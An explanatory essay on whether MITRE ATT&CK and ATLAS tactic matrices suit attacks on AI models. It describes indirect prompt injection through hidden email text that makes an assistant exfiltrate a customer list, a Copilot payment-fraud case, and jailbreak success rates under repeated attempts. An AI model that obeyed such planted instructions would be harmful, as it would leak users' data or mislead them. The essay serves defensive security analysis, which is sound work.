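# Whether tactic matrices such as MITRE ATLAS fit attacks on probabilistic AI models

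## What a tactic matrix is and how MITRE ATLAS applies it to AI

A tactic matrix is a table of what computer intruders do. Each column stands for a goal an intruder may have during an attack, such as getting into a network or stealing data, and the cells beneath it list known ways of reaching that goal. The best-known example is ATT&CK, published since 2015 by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Security teams use it to describe break-ins in shared terms and to check which kinds of behaviour they would detect. In 2020 MITRE began a second table with the same layout, now called ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems.

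Experts disagree about whether the matrix format suits attacks on AI models. Critics point out that the same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and that there is often no specific defect to fix afterwards. The whole attack may be a single typed message. Some entries in the matrix are also closer to misuse of a working system than to a break-in. Supporters value the matrix mainly as a common language for security teams, who already know how to read it.

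### An ordinary intrusion in ATT&CK

Take a break-in of a very common sort. A clerk in an accounts department receives an email that appears to come from her own IT staff. It links to a copy of the company's login page, where she types her password. That evening the intruder logs in as her, opens a shared drive, packs several hundred customer files into a compressed archive and uploads the archive to a cloud storage account of his own. In ATT&CK the episode breaks down like this:

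| What happened | Tactic (the goal) | Technique (the method) |
|---|---|---|
| The email draws out the clerk's password | Reconnaissance | Phishing for Information |
| The intruder logs in with it | Initial Access | Valid Accounts |
| He takes files from the shared drive | Collection | Data from Network Shared Drive |
| He packs them into an archive | Collection | Archive Collected Data |
| He uploads the archive | Exfiltration | Exfiltration Over Web Service |

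MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how". Many techniques have sub-techniques, which are narrower versions of the same method. A procedure is what one intruder did in one attack, which here was the forged notice from IT, the lookalike login page and the evening login. A procedure can involve several techniques. In MITRE's example, an intruder uses three techniques when using PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to inject code into a running process and read passwords from its memory. A case study, such as the very small one in the table above, describes a whole attack step by step and lists a technique for each step.

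The email in the first row counts as gathering information because it only collects a password. ATT&CK's Phishing technique, which is under Initial Access, covers messages that give the intruder a way in directly, typically by getting his code to run. A deceptive email can therefore belong in either column, depending on what the sender wanted from it. Valid Accounts appears in several columns because a working password also helps an intruder stay in the network and gain higher permissions.

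### ATT&CK's design rules

In the design paper *MITRE ATT&CK* (2018, revised 2020), Strom, Applebaum and colleagues trace the ATT&CK table to FMX, a research environment that MITRE set up in 2010 on a live part of its own network. One team imitated known intruders there while another tried to detect them, and the measure of success was "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" To answer that, both teams needed the same list of what real intruders do. The first version, from 2013, dealt mainly with Windows networks. The public release of May 2015 had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. By October 2026, the table for enterprise networks had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month.

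Strom and colleagues set out three ideas behind the content. One is that the table takes the adversary's point of view. Its headings name the intruder's goals, whereas many older schemes start from the property a defender wants to protect or the severity of a flaw. Another is that entries should follow observed use. Most come from public reports of incidents, usually the work of organised and persistent groups, but the editors also admit published research on new methods if they think intruders are likely to use them.

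Techniques are meant to describe attacks at a middle level of detail, where a defender can link each one to something to watch for or block. Broad models of an attack's life cycle explain the general course of events, but they don't connect a particular action to a particular defence. Databases of exploits and malware have many entries, but these are far removed from the circumstances in which anyone would use them.

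Two examples in the paper show how the editors apply this. SQL injection, which means entering database commands through a carelessly built web form, is common and has many variants. Strom and colleagues kept it within a broader technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application, because the variants don't call for fundamentally different detection or repair. Process Injection, in which an intruder hides code inside a running program, has its own entry because many groups use it and its core behaviour is distinct from related methods. The decision to split a technique therefore depends largely on whether defenders would respond differently to each part.

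MITRE changes columns for similar reasons. It originally included Collection in Exfiltration, but separated them because an intruder may gather data at one time and remove it at another, and the chance of detection differs between the two. It added the Impact column in 2019 because the existing columns were designed around data theft and did not cover ransomware or attackers who only wipe disks.

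The matrix is not meant as a timeline, although its columns run roughly from reconnaissance on the left to damage on the right. Strom and colleagues treat tactics as "tags", and a technique may carry several. MITRE says in its FAQ that tactics "are unordered and may not all occur in a single intrusion".

The matrix is also not meant as a checklist. Strom and colleagues call coverage of every technique unrealistic and give the example of ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders run it to learn about the network, but technicians run it all day, so an alert on every use would produce more alerts than an analyst could review. Recording each use would not cover the technique either, because an intruder can get the same information with a different command. Each technique includes many procedures, and nobody can list them all in advance.

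### The kill chain

People often speak of ATT&CK and the kill chain as if they were one thing. The kill chain is older and makes a much stronger claim. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted it from American military targeting doctrine while working at Lockheed Martin, the defence contractor. It has seven phases:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruder chooses and researches a target.
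2. Weaponization: he couples an exploit with a remote-control program, often inside a document.
3. Delivery: he sends the result to the target, for instance as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation: his code runs, through a software flaw or because a user falls for a trick.
5. Installation: the remote-control program settles on the machine.
6. Command and control: the machine contacts the intruder's server and takes orders.
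7. Actions on objectives: he does what he came for, most often copying data out.

The order matters because an intruder must get through every phase to reach his objective. A defender who blocks any one phase therefore defeats that attempt. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that persistent intruders have no inherent advantage over defenders, because they keep coming back with tools that the previous attempt exposed.

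The paper illustrates the argument with three attempts by the same group over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered a previously unknown exploit in the process. In March the group sent the same exploit in new packaging by a new route. It got past the earlier defences, but another defence in the chain stopped it. By June the defenders had protection in place from weaponization through to command and control. Hutchins and colleagues also argued against the assumption, common in incident response, that every compromise comes from a fixable flaw. They thought it was already failing in 2011, well before anyone raised the same problem about language models.

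The clerk's case fits this scheme poorly. The intruder logged in with a real password, installed nothing on her computer, and had no machine reporting back to him, so the fifth and sixth phases are empty. ATT&CK can accommodate the case because none of its columns is compulsory. However, its tags only describe what happened. Unlike the phases, they don't imply that blocking any one of them would have stopped the attack.

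### What ATLAS takes from ATT&CK and what it adds

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. According to CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS*, MITRE built it with Microsoft and other industry and academic contributors, first as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in 2020 and then under its present name from 2021. MITRE (2023) describes it as modelled after ATT&CK and complementary to it. An analyst can use both matrices on one incident, for example when someone breaks into a company's network and then tampers with its fraud-detection model.

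The July 2026 data file of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) contains 16 tactics, 14 of which reference a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. In AI Model Access, the attacker tries to gain some level of access to the model, from full knowledge of its internals to sending it questions through a product that uses it. In AI Attack Staging, the attacker prepares an attack on the model, for example by training a stand-in copy to practise on, poisoning the target, or crafting inputs that will mislead it. Some of this work happens offline, where the defender can't see it, and MITRE notes that this makes it hard to mitigate.

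MITRE adapted some of the columns it borrowed from ATT&CK to AI. Persistence, which in ATT&CK means keeping a foothold on a machine, also covers leaving behind poisoned training data or an altered model in ATLAS. Defense Evasion now means avoiding AI-enabled security software. Other columns changed little, and the definition of Credential Access, for example, doesn't mention AI. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April record that ATT&CK has since split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, but the July data for ATLAS still had the old column.

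Published figures for the size of ATLAS disagree, partly because it keeps growing. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report a move to monthly releases and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one project with industry. The other reason is that some people count sub-techniques and some don't:

- In October 2021, MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) gave 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 15 case studies.
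- In September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gave 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. The data file dates the present sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement, to the following month.
- In May 2026, the data from MITRE (2026) had 16 tactics and 101 techniques, apparently without sub-techniques.
- EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, from a company that certifies security staff, gives 16 tactics, 178 techniques, 37 mitigations and 68 case studies. The 178 almost certainly includes sub-techniques.

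The count of 16 tactics is therefore certain, but the technique count is less so. ATLAS has somewhat over 100 techniques, or nearly 180 entries including sub-techniques. ATT&CK's enterprise matrix is about four times as large when sub-techniques are included.

A deeper difference between ATLAS and ATT&CK is in their evidence. Strom and colleagues foresaw that people would apply their method to fields with few reported attacks, and expected the resulting tables to contain a good deal of material that was theoretical or came from red teams, specialists who test a system by attacking it on its owner's behalf. They thought this worthwhile but did not want the result called ATT&CK. ATLAS fits that description fairly well, since MITRE builds it from realistic demonstrations as well as real attacks.

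Since September 2025, the ATLAS data has included a maturity grade for each technique: Feasible if it has worked in research, Demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and Realized if a real attacker has used it in an incident. For instance, collecting an organisation's publicly available models and datasets is Realized, whereas studying its journal articles for clues is only Feasible. The grade measures how good the evidence is that a technique has worked somewhere, not how often it works.

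The case studies vary in the same way. In one that MITRE highlighted in 2023, attackers deceived a facial-recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, and losses exceeded $77 million. MITRE also quickly investigates new incidents and maps them to the matrix. Its *OpenClaw Investigation*, for example, covers attacks on an AI agent that acts across its users' systems without continuous human supervision.

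### Why a learned model counts as probabilistic

Programmers write the rules of an ordinary login system by hand, such as letting the user in if the password matches. Training produces a language model or an image classifier instead, by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the model gives good answers on a large body of examples. The model's behaviour on any new input follows from those numbers. People call such a model probabilistic for two reasons, which are easy to confuse.

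One reason is sampling. A language model produces text in pieces called tokens, one at a time. At each step, the model computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, and software converts that score into a probability, which is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j, where T is a setting called temperature. The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Two people who send the same message may therefore get different replies, and a harmful request that the model refuses once may succeed when it is sent again unchanged. Lowering the temperature towards zero removes nearly all of this randomness, because the software then almost always picks the most likely token.

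The other reason applies even then. A classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs divides all possible photographs into two regions, and the border between them is its decision boundary. Training puts the boundary in a sensible place for photographs like those in the examples. Elsewhere its course can be strange, and neither the developer nor the attacker knows exactly where it runs. Suppose a faint pattern, laid over 100 photographs of cats, makes the classifier answer "dog" for 70 of them. This may involve no randomness, in which case the pattern will work on the same 70 photographs every time and fail on the other 30. The 70 per cent is the share of this collection on which the pattern works, and an attacker can use it to estimate the chance of success on a new photograph.

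The natural measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts or targets on which it works, and attackers try to raise it. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Crafting* (LLM is short for large language model) describes a technique in which the adversary may keep revising a prompt until it works consistently.

### The main kinds of attack

An evasion attack alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. The pattern laid over the cats is an example, as is changing a few bytes in a malicious file so that an AI virus scanner passes it. A poisoning attack happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the data a model learns from, for example to make a spam filter treat any message containing a certain phrase as harmless.

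Prompt injection places an attacker's instructions in a language model's input. It is indirect if the instructions arrive in content that the model reads for someone else. For example, a person asks an assistant to summarise her email, and one of the emails tells the assistant to forward the rest to a stranger. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained or instructed it to refuse, such as giving directions for making a weapon. The jailbreaker is often the user, whereas the victim of an indirect injection is usually an innocent user. The two can occur together when the planted text has to overcome a refusal before the model will act on it.

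Other lists group attacks differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes privacy breaches and abuse alongside evasion and poisoning. In ATLAS, prompt injection and jailbreaking are techniques, so each falls under one or more tactics. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* defines jailbreaking more broadly than everyday usage does, because it includes changing a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training. It lists two purposes for jailbreaking a model: getting past its guidelines, which is Defense Evasion, and making it use tools on the attacker's behalf, which is Privilege Escalation.

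### What it would mean for the matrix to fit

The matrix could fit attacks on AI in some senses and not in others. At a minimum, analysts should be able to place every attack somewhere in it. This standard is easy to meet. Even a table with a single cell marked "attack on the model" would pass, and MITRE can add a technique or a column for any attack that doesn't fit the existing ones.

A harder requirement is that attacks that differ in important ways should get different places in the matrix. One jailbreak might work once in a thousand attempts on a single model, and another nearly every time on a dozen models, but ATLAS labels both LLM Jailbreak. Whether that is a defect depends on what the label is for. ATT&CK has always deliberately put many procedures in one cell, but its editors had a rule, based on detection and repair, for when to stop.

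Two analysts who read the same incident report should also choose the same cells, because otherwise the matrix doesn't give them a common language. They could disagree even about the clerk's email, which one might place under Reconnaissance and the other under Initial Access. A jailbreak invites a similar disagreement, because the choice between Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation depends on what the attacker wanted, which a log of the conversation may not reveal. Finer cells tend to help analysts tell attacks apart but make them less likely to agree on which cell to choose.

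Finally, placing an attack in the matrix should help a defender act. ATT&CK has had this purpose since it began as a scoring sheet. This is the hardest of the four tests to meet, because a label can be correct and still be of little use. Strom and colleagues concede this about Valid Accounts, since people log in all the time and a login without further context rarely justifies an alert. Similarly, after an analyst has correctly labeled a prompt as an injection or a jailbreak, the defender still has to know what to watch, what to change, and how much safer the change will make the system.

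## The case for the matrix as a common language for security teams

When a company's AI assistant leaks a customer list, a security analyst usually has to find out what happened, and she has probably described intrusions in ATT&CK's terms for years. Supporters of the matrix would rather add to those terms than give her a second set. MITRE (2026) calls ATT&CK "a common language for threat-informed defense", meaning defence based on the known behaviour of attackers.

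### The argument of 2020

In 2020, Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which later became ATLAS. Eleven organisations contributed, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. Microsoft named security analysts as the main audience because it regarded securing machine learning as "an infosec problem". It kept ATT&CK's layout so that analysts "do not have to learn a new or different framework".

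The case for the matrix depends largely on whether attacks on AI models are an information security problem. If only the people who train a model can do anything about an attack on it, a table that suits analysts is written for the wrong readers. Microsoft found that attackers go beyond the model, combining methods specific to machine learning with phishing and lateral movement (working from one machine in a network to the next). It also found that stealing a model is a step towards evasion rather than the attacker's final aim.

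Suppose an intruder phishes an engineer at a bank, moves from her laptop to the server that holds the bank's fraud model, and copies the model. He tests transactions on the copy until he finds a pattern it doesn't flag, then uses that pattern on the bank. The steps up to the theft belong in a classification of network intrusions, and the later ones in a classification of attacks on models. Because ATT&CK and ATLAS share a format, an analyst can write the whole case as a single list of steps, and may then notice that the best place to stop the attack was the engineer's inbox.

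Microsoft supported its case with a survey of 28 organisations, among them Fortune 500 companies, governments, non-profits and smaller firms. Twenty-five, including larger ones, said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems and wanted guidance. Security analysts in particular tended to think of attacks on models as a futuristic concern.

Microsoft disagreed with the analysts. It pointed out that the first CVE (a public identifier for one specific vulnerability in a product) for a machine-learning component in a commercial system had appeared in 2020. The CERT team at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute had also issued its first vulnerability note on machine learning, warning that attackers could make many current systems misclassify inputs at will.

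The sample of 28 is small, and the answers date from before most companies had language-model assistants to attack. The figure of 25 also concerns a lack of tools, which a scanner or a model that is harder to fool might address better than a matrix would. The analysts' indifference is better evidence for the familiar format, because people who think a threat is remote are unlikely to study a new classification of it.

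Microsoft described attacks on machine learning as inherently different from attacks on corporate networks, and called the matrix a first attempt. To keep it realistic, Microsoft and MITRE filled the first version with attacker behaviour they had vetted as effective against production systems.

### One injection, from report to test

The practical benefit is easiest to see in an example. Suppose a manufacturer gives its staff an AI assistant that can read their mailboxes, search the customer database and send email. A stranger posing as a supplier emails a sales manager. Below the visible message, in white text on a white background, he has added an instruction to look up the firm's largest customers and send the list to an outside address. The next morning, the manager asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail. It does so, but it also follows the hidden instruction and sends the list.

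The analyst who investigates reports it as LLM Prompt Injection, under the sub-technique Indirect (AML.T0051.001). MITRE's *Indirect* fits her case well because it mentions that the attacker may hide the prompt from the user.

She adds Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation to cover the loss of the list. Zenity, a company that secures AI agents and helped MITRE write this entry, explains that the attacker uses a prompt to trigger a tool that can write or send data. The stolen data travels in the tool's input, as part of what looks like a legitimate action, such as sending an email or updating a customer record.

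ATLAS technique numbers are useful mainly because people describe the same kind of incident in different ways. One engineer may call an incident a poisoned email and another may call it a hijacked assistant, but both can search for AML.T0051. They would find, for example, *AI Prompt Injection*, an advisory from the data-protection company Cohesity that maps the attacks it describes to AML.T0051 and two other ATLAS techniques. Cohesity attributes these breaches to the way language models work, not to a CVE or a software flaw. A technique number can still cover them, just as ATT&CK has a number for phishing, which also can't be fixed with a patch.

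A technique's tactic, or column in the matrix, is less settled than its number. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* describes the technique as a possible way to gain initial access, get past a model's defences and issue privileged commands, each of which corresponds to a different tactic. Yet PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Injection*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS entry, lists only one tactic, Execution, which covers getting a system to run the attacker's instructions. Our analyst can still find similar cases by searching for the technique, but a count of incidents by tactic would depend heavily on which tactics the entry lists.

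Next she looks for a defence. ATLAS links techniques to mitigations, and PromptRiskDB shows six for prompt injection. One mitigation in ATLAS is Generative AI Guidelines, which are instructions that the developer places around the user's input. For instance, the manufacturer could tell its assistant never to act on a request it finds inside an email.

The assistant may not obey, so the developers need a test. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) proposed automated tests of this mitigation against prompt injection during application development. The manufacturer might plant instructions in dummy emails and reject any build in which the assistant follows them.

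Secure AI, MITRE's project with industry, has prepared something similar for company chatbots. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that carry out prompt injections and let the user choose which model to attack. They plan to connect this work to Caldera, MITRE's program for imitating intruders automatically, which security teams already use with ATT&CK.

Finally, the manufacturer can compare its incident with someone else's. Zenity Labs contributed a case study to ATLAS in which an outsider takes control of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, without access to any employee's account. When a user asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details, a prompt the attacker planted makes it give a fraudulent answer, which may send a payment to the wrong account.

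Both attackers reached the assistant from outside through text, but one wanted to get data out of the company and the other wanted to get false data to an employee. The manufacturer might have responded to its own incident by blocking emails to unknown addresses. The comparison shows that this would not have stopped the fraud, because nothing had to leave the company.

The step from attack to defence is the weakest in this sequence. MITRE also maintains D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive measures that links attacks to defences through the digital objects both involve, such as files or network traffic. MITRE has not yet defined any such objects for Indirect and invites readers to contribute them. The analyst therefore has a list of mitigations from ATLAS but can't yet use D3FEND to find more. The comparison with Zenity's case also assumes that the other analyst chose the same label, which labelling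 experiments would need to test.

### Who contributes to ATLAS

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that works with member companies, started Secure AI in 2024 to expand ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 firms for their contributions. Five are banks: Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered. The others include security companies such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet, along with Microsoft, Siemens, Verizon Business and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare.

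By May 2026, the project had helped produce more than 10 new mitigations and 20 new case studies, in addition to new techniques. It also built new forms that let outsiders propose entries. Releases are now monthly, so new attack methods can be numbered without a long delay.

Zenity Labs, one of the specialist contributors, supplied eight techniques and four sub-techniques, most of them about AI agents. One entry that MITRE added in 2025 covers attackers who study an agent's configuration, with separate sub-techniques for finding out which tools the agent has and what triggers it. In the same update, MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise as AI Agent Tool Invocation. "Plugin" was the usual word for a language model's add-ons in 2023, but it was out of date within about two years.

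This is good evidence that people use ATLAS and that some large companies will put work into it. Being widely used is part of what makes a common language valuable, since better terms that nobody used would not have helped the manufacturer find Zenity's case. The mix of contributors also matters, because it includes banks and a hospital operator, which have to defend AI systems, as well as firms that sell security products.

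However, a company can adopt ATLAS without judging whether it describes attacks well. Its analysts may already know the layout, and its software may already have a field for technique numbers. Once enough other companies use the same labels, it has a reason to use them too, even if they are mediocre. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among the 16 firms, so the list mostly reflects the judgement of organisations that buy or protect AI systems. The developers who train the best-known models might draw the distinctions differently.

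An AI developer's use of ATT&CK doesn't settle this either. Anthropic used ATT&CK to classify the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, and found examples of all 14 tactics in the version it used. But the account holders were using its model to carry out attacks, not attacking the model. Anthropic also chose accounts that it had enough detail to classify.

### How ATT&CK changed in 2026

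Some objections to the matrix apply only to a particular column, and MITRE can change columns. Defense Evasion had been one of ATT&CK's largest columns. It covered both hiding from security software and switching it off, although defenders notice these in different ways. Antivirus software keeps running and reports nothing when an intruder disguises his program as a Windows component, but if he disables the software, a defender may notice that it has gone silent.

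The April release of ATT&CK, v19, put Stealth and Defense Impairment in separate columns. The security company Positive Technologies explains in *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) that Stealth covers behaviour that blends in with normal operations, while Defense Impairment covers disrupting security mechanisms, for instance by deleting logs. The division follows the attacker's intent, and some techniques appear in both columns.

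MITRE tried to keep the disruption small. It explained its reasons in March, a month before the release, and published guidance on the transition. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, written for teams that had to update their systems, reports that most techniques kept their numbers and only changed columns. A few techniques moved elsewhere, to Lateral Movement, Privilege Escalation or Execution. A conversion file lists what happened to each technique.

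The cells can also change. In the same release, MITRE regrouped two separate techniques in its matrix for industrial control systems, Default Credentials and Hardcoded Credentials, as sub-techniques of a broader entry called Insecure Credentials.

Such revisions still make older records harder to interpret. Stealth now has the number TA0005, which used to belong to Defense Evasion. An old report that recorded an intruder disabling antivirus software only as TA0005 now appears to describe stealth. A team that wants to compare its incidents over several years has to convert the earlier records first.

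If ATLAS also split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, jailbreaks, which it places partly under Defense Evasion, would be hard to classify. A jailbroken model keeps running and may raise no alarm, which resembles Stealth. But the jailbreak has also disabled the model's refusals, which are themselves a defence, and that resembles Defense Impairment. MITRE could list jailbreaks in both columns, but the distinction would then be less informative for AI than it is for antivirus software.

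ATT&CK also began to cover AI in 2026, at first mainly as a tool for attackers. D3 Security counted two new techniques of this sort in April. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's list of changes includes one of them, which covers adversaries who query public AI services. The same list cites research on invisible Unicode characters, which attackers have used to conceal malicious code from human reviewers and to pass hidden instructions to language models. This supports Microsoft's view from 2020 that old and new methods overlap.

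The October release went further, with additions to the enterprise matrix that MITRE describes as both "AI-focused and AI-enabled". They include prompt injection and the removal of information through AI agents, according to *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site. An analyst who has never opened ATLAS will therefore come across prompt injection in the matrix she already uses for other attacks.

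For supporters, this is the strongest institutional endorsement so far. ATT&CK's editors mostly admit behaviour that real intruders have used, and they judged that an attack on a language model belonged alongside phishing and stolen passwords. It is still a small step, since the whole enterprise matrix grew by only five techniques and four sub-techniques between the April and October releases, and not all of these concern AI.

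The change also leaves MITRE with two entries for prompt injection, one in each matrix, with different numbers. MITRE has dealt with a similar problem for tactics, the columns of the matrix. It stores the matching ATT&CK number beside a borrowed tactic in the ATLAS data file, such as TA0043 for Reconnaissance, so that software can treat the two as equivalent. Prompt injection needs a similar link, or a search for one number will miss the incidents that analysts filed under the other.

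### Critics who kept the format

Several people who found ATLAS too coarse made another matrix, or something close to one. Howard (2025), in *InjectLab*, wrote that ATLAS gives an excellent high-level view of AI risks but too little detail on attacks made through the wording of a prompt. His examples were identity override, in which the attacker gets the model to take on a different identity, and jailbreak templates, ready-made texts for overcoming refusals. He designed a matrix only for prompt-based attacks, with six tactics and 19 techniques, and included advice on detecting and mitigating each technique.

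In one of his examples, an engineer reading a chatbot's logs notices that someone keeps asking the model what its instructions are. In ATLAS, she might record this as an attempt to extract the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. With InjectLab's narrower entry, Prompt Leakage via Summaries, she could write an alert for that particular style of question.

Howard's choice suggests that someone can be dissatisfied with the contents of ATLAS and still find the format useful. It would be stronger evidence if he had tried an alternative. He adopted the format because ATT&CK had worked well for ordinary computer systems, and he acknowledges that InjectLab is based more on "structured conjecture" and practical experience than on formal research. He was a student working alone and had not yet validated the matrix with security teams.

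InjectLab is laid out like ATT&CK, but its columns also differ in kind from MITRE's, because several don't show why the attacker acted. The first column, Prompt Injection, is a technique in ATLAS. Another, Role Override, describes what the attacker does to the model but not what he hopes to gain. An attacker who overrides a chatbot's role may want a discount, a recipe for a poison or a customer's address.

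HiddenLayer, a company that protects AI models, deliberately separated methods from objectives in APE, its taxonomy of adversarial prompts, which it updated in June 2026. HiddenLayer praises ATT&CK but observes that tactics such as Initial Access and Exfiltration describe both a phase of an attack and the attacker's goal. APE keeps the words "tactic" and "technique" for methods that an analyst can see in a prompt, and it lists the attacker's objectives separately. This is sensible for a log of conversations, which shows a prompt's wording but often not its purpose.

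CrowdStrike, one of the 16 firms in Secure AI, also maintains its own, more detailed taxonomy of prompt injections. It can use ATLAS to talk to other companies and its own taxonomy to build detection products. On this view, a common language doesn't have to contain every distinction specialists need, much as doctors use a standard code for a diagnosis and put the details in their notes. This works as long as each specialist entry translates into one entry in the shared matrix, but InjectLab's columns show that the translation quickly becomes awkward.

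Another difficulty is that Howard's tests can miss vulnerabilities that appear only some of the time. For each technique, he supplies a file with a prompt, an example of a safe response and an example of a vulnerable one. A small program copies the prompt so that the tester can paste it into a chatbot and compare the answer with the examples. Howard borrowed this design from Atomic Red Team, a library of small tests for ATT&CK techniques on ordinary computers, where a command run twice on the same machine will normally do the same thing. A chatbot's answers can vary, so one that gives the vulnerable answer one time in ten will usually pass a single test.

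## The objection that attacks on models succeed only with some probability

Critics object that the matrix format leaves out how likely an attack is to succeed. A cell in ATLAS records that a technique exists, and a coverage map is a copy of the matrix with cells coloured to show what an organisation can detect or block. Neither shows how often an attack works, against which defences, or after how many tries, which are the facts that matter for a probabilistic model.

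The manufacturer whose assistant obeyed a hidden instruction in an email might install a filter, send the assistant 50 emails with planted instructions, see no leak and colour LLM Prompt Injection green. If one such email in 200 still works, a test of this size will miss the problem 78% of the time, but an attacker who keeps sending emails will probably find it.

### How small chances add up

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

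1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is 39% after 100 tries and 92% after 500. An attacker who can easily retry needs only 200 attempts on average to get past a defence that stops 99.5% of them.

The formula can also exaggerate the danger, because p is often an average over targets that differ. Suppose half of a group of assistants have p = 1% and the other half can't be fooled at all. The average is still 0.5%, but the results of repeated attempts are different:

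| Tries per target | Share broken if every target has p = 0.5% | Share broken if half have p = 1% and half have zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 39% | 32% |
| 500 | 92% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% |

After 500 tries, the attacker has broken into nearly all of the vulnerable assistants, and further tries yield almost no new break-ins. A tester who made only ten tries per assistant could not have told the vulnerable assistants from the others.

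This happens whenever p varies between targets. The share of targets that survive n tries is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ across them. For more than one try, that average is always higher than the value at the average p, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls steeply at first and then flattens out as p rises. An average rate therefore overstates how many targets will fall. It also understates the risk to the weak ones, since each vulnerable assistant in the example has a 99% chance of falling within 500 tries, compared with the 92% that the average rate gives.

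Repeated attempts are also not always independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a success rate after N attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ, either through random variation in the attack or through randomness in the model or its defences. Showing the same altered photograph to a cat classifier 500 times counts as one attempt, because the classifier gives the same answer each time. The paper recommends a simple check: divide the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. In its main tests the result was between 0.97 and 1.00, so nearly every attempt drew a new response.

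Attackers can also learn from their failures. In that case p rises as they go, and a formula based on their first attempts will give too low a figure.

### Repeated jailbreaks

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how often repeated attempts alone could get harmful answers from the leading models of the time. They sent each of 159 harmful requests from a standard test set in many randomly altered versions, stopping when the model gave a harmful answer or after 10,000 tries. They checked the apparent successes by hand. When asked once in plain words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one of the 159 requests (0.6%). This rose to 41% of requests with 100 altered versions and 78% with 10,000. On GPT-4o, 100 tries per request cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests.

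Randomly altering the request helped more than repeating it. With 500 tries, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as the same request unchanged, depending on the model. At temperature zero, where a model nearly always picks its most likely words, repeating the unchanged request gained very little.

When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. If an analyst investigating an incident finds such a prompt in a log and replays it five times, she has about a one in three chance of seeing only refusals. She may then conclude that the report was wrong or that the developer has fixed the problem. An ATLAS case study would correctly list the prompt as a jailbreak, but a reader couldn't tell from that label that the prompt usually fails.

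Hughes and colleagues also found that the success rate rose smoothly with the number of tries. If S is the share of requests that succeed within N tries, −log S was close to aN⁻ᵇ, where a and b are constants fitted to each model. They predicted the share after 10,000 tries from the results of the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law. It also cites earlier work showing that averaging over requests with different success rates produces curves of this general shape. The half-and-half example above is a simplified version with two groups. On this reading, the curve mainly reflects the mix of easy and hard requests in the test set. It may predict the total for that set quite well, but it doesn't show whether a particular request will ever succeed.

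### Prompt injection by number of attempts

Tests of prompt injection show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. The formula for independent attempts predicts 38% after ten and 99% after 100. It is therefore fairly accurate for short attacks but overestimates the success of long ones, as one would expect if some test situations are much harder to break than others.

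The success rate also depends heavily on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts on the next version, Opus 4.6, all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model was operating a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In ATLAS, an analyst would label all of these attacks indirect prompt injection.

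### The same defence against a stronger attacker

The chance of success also depends on who is attacking. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Researchers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program not adapted to it.

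Nasr and colleagues used programs that generate a prompt, check how the defended system responds and use the result to improve the next one. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

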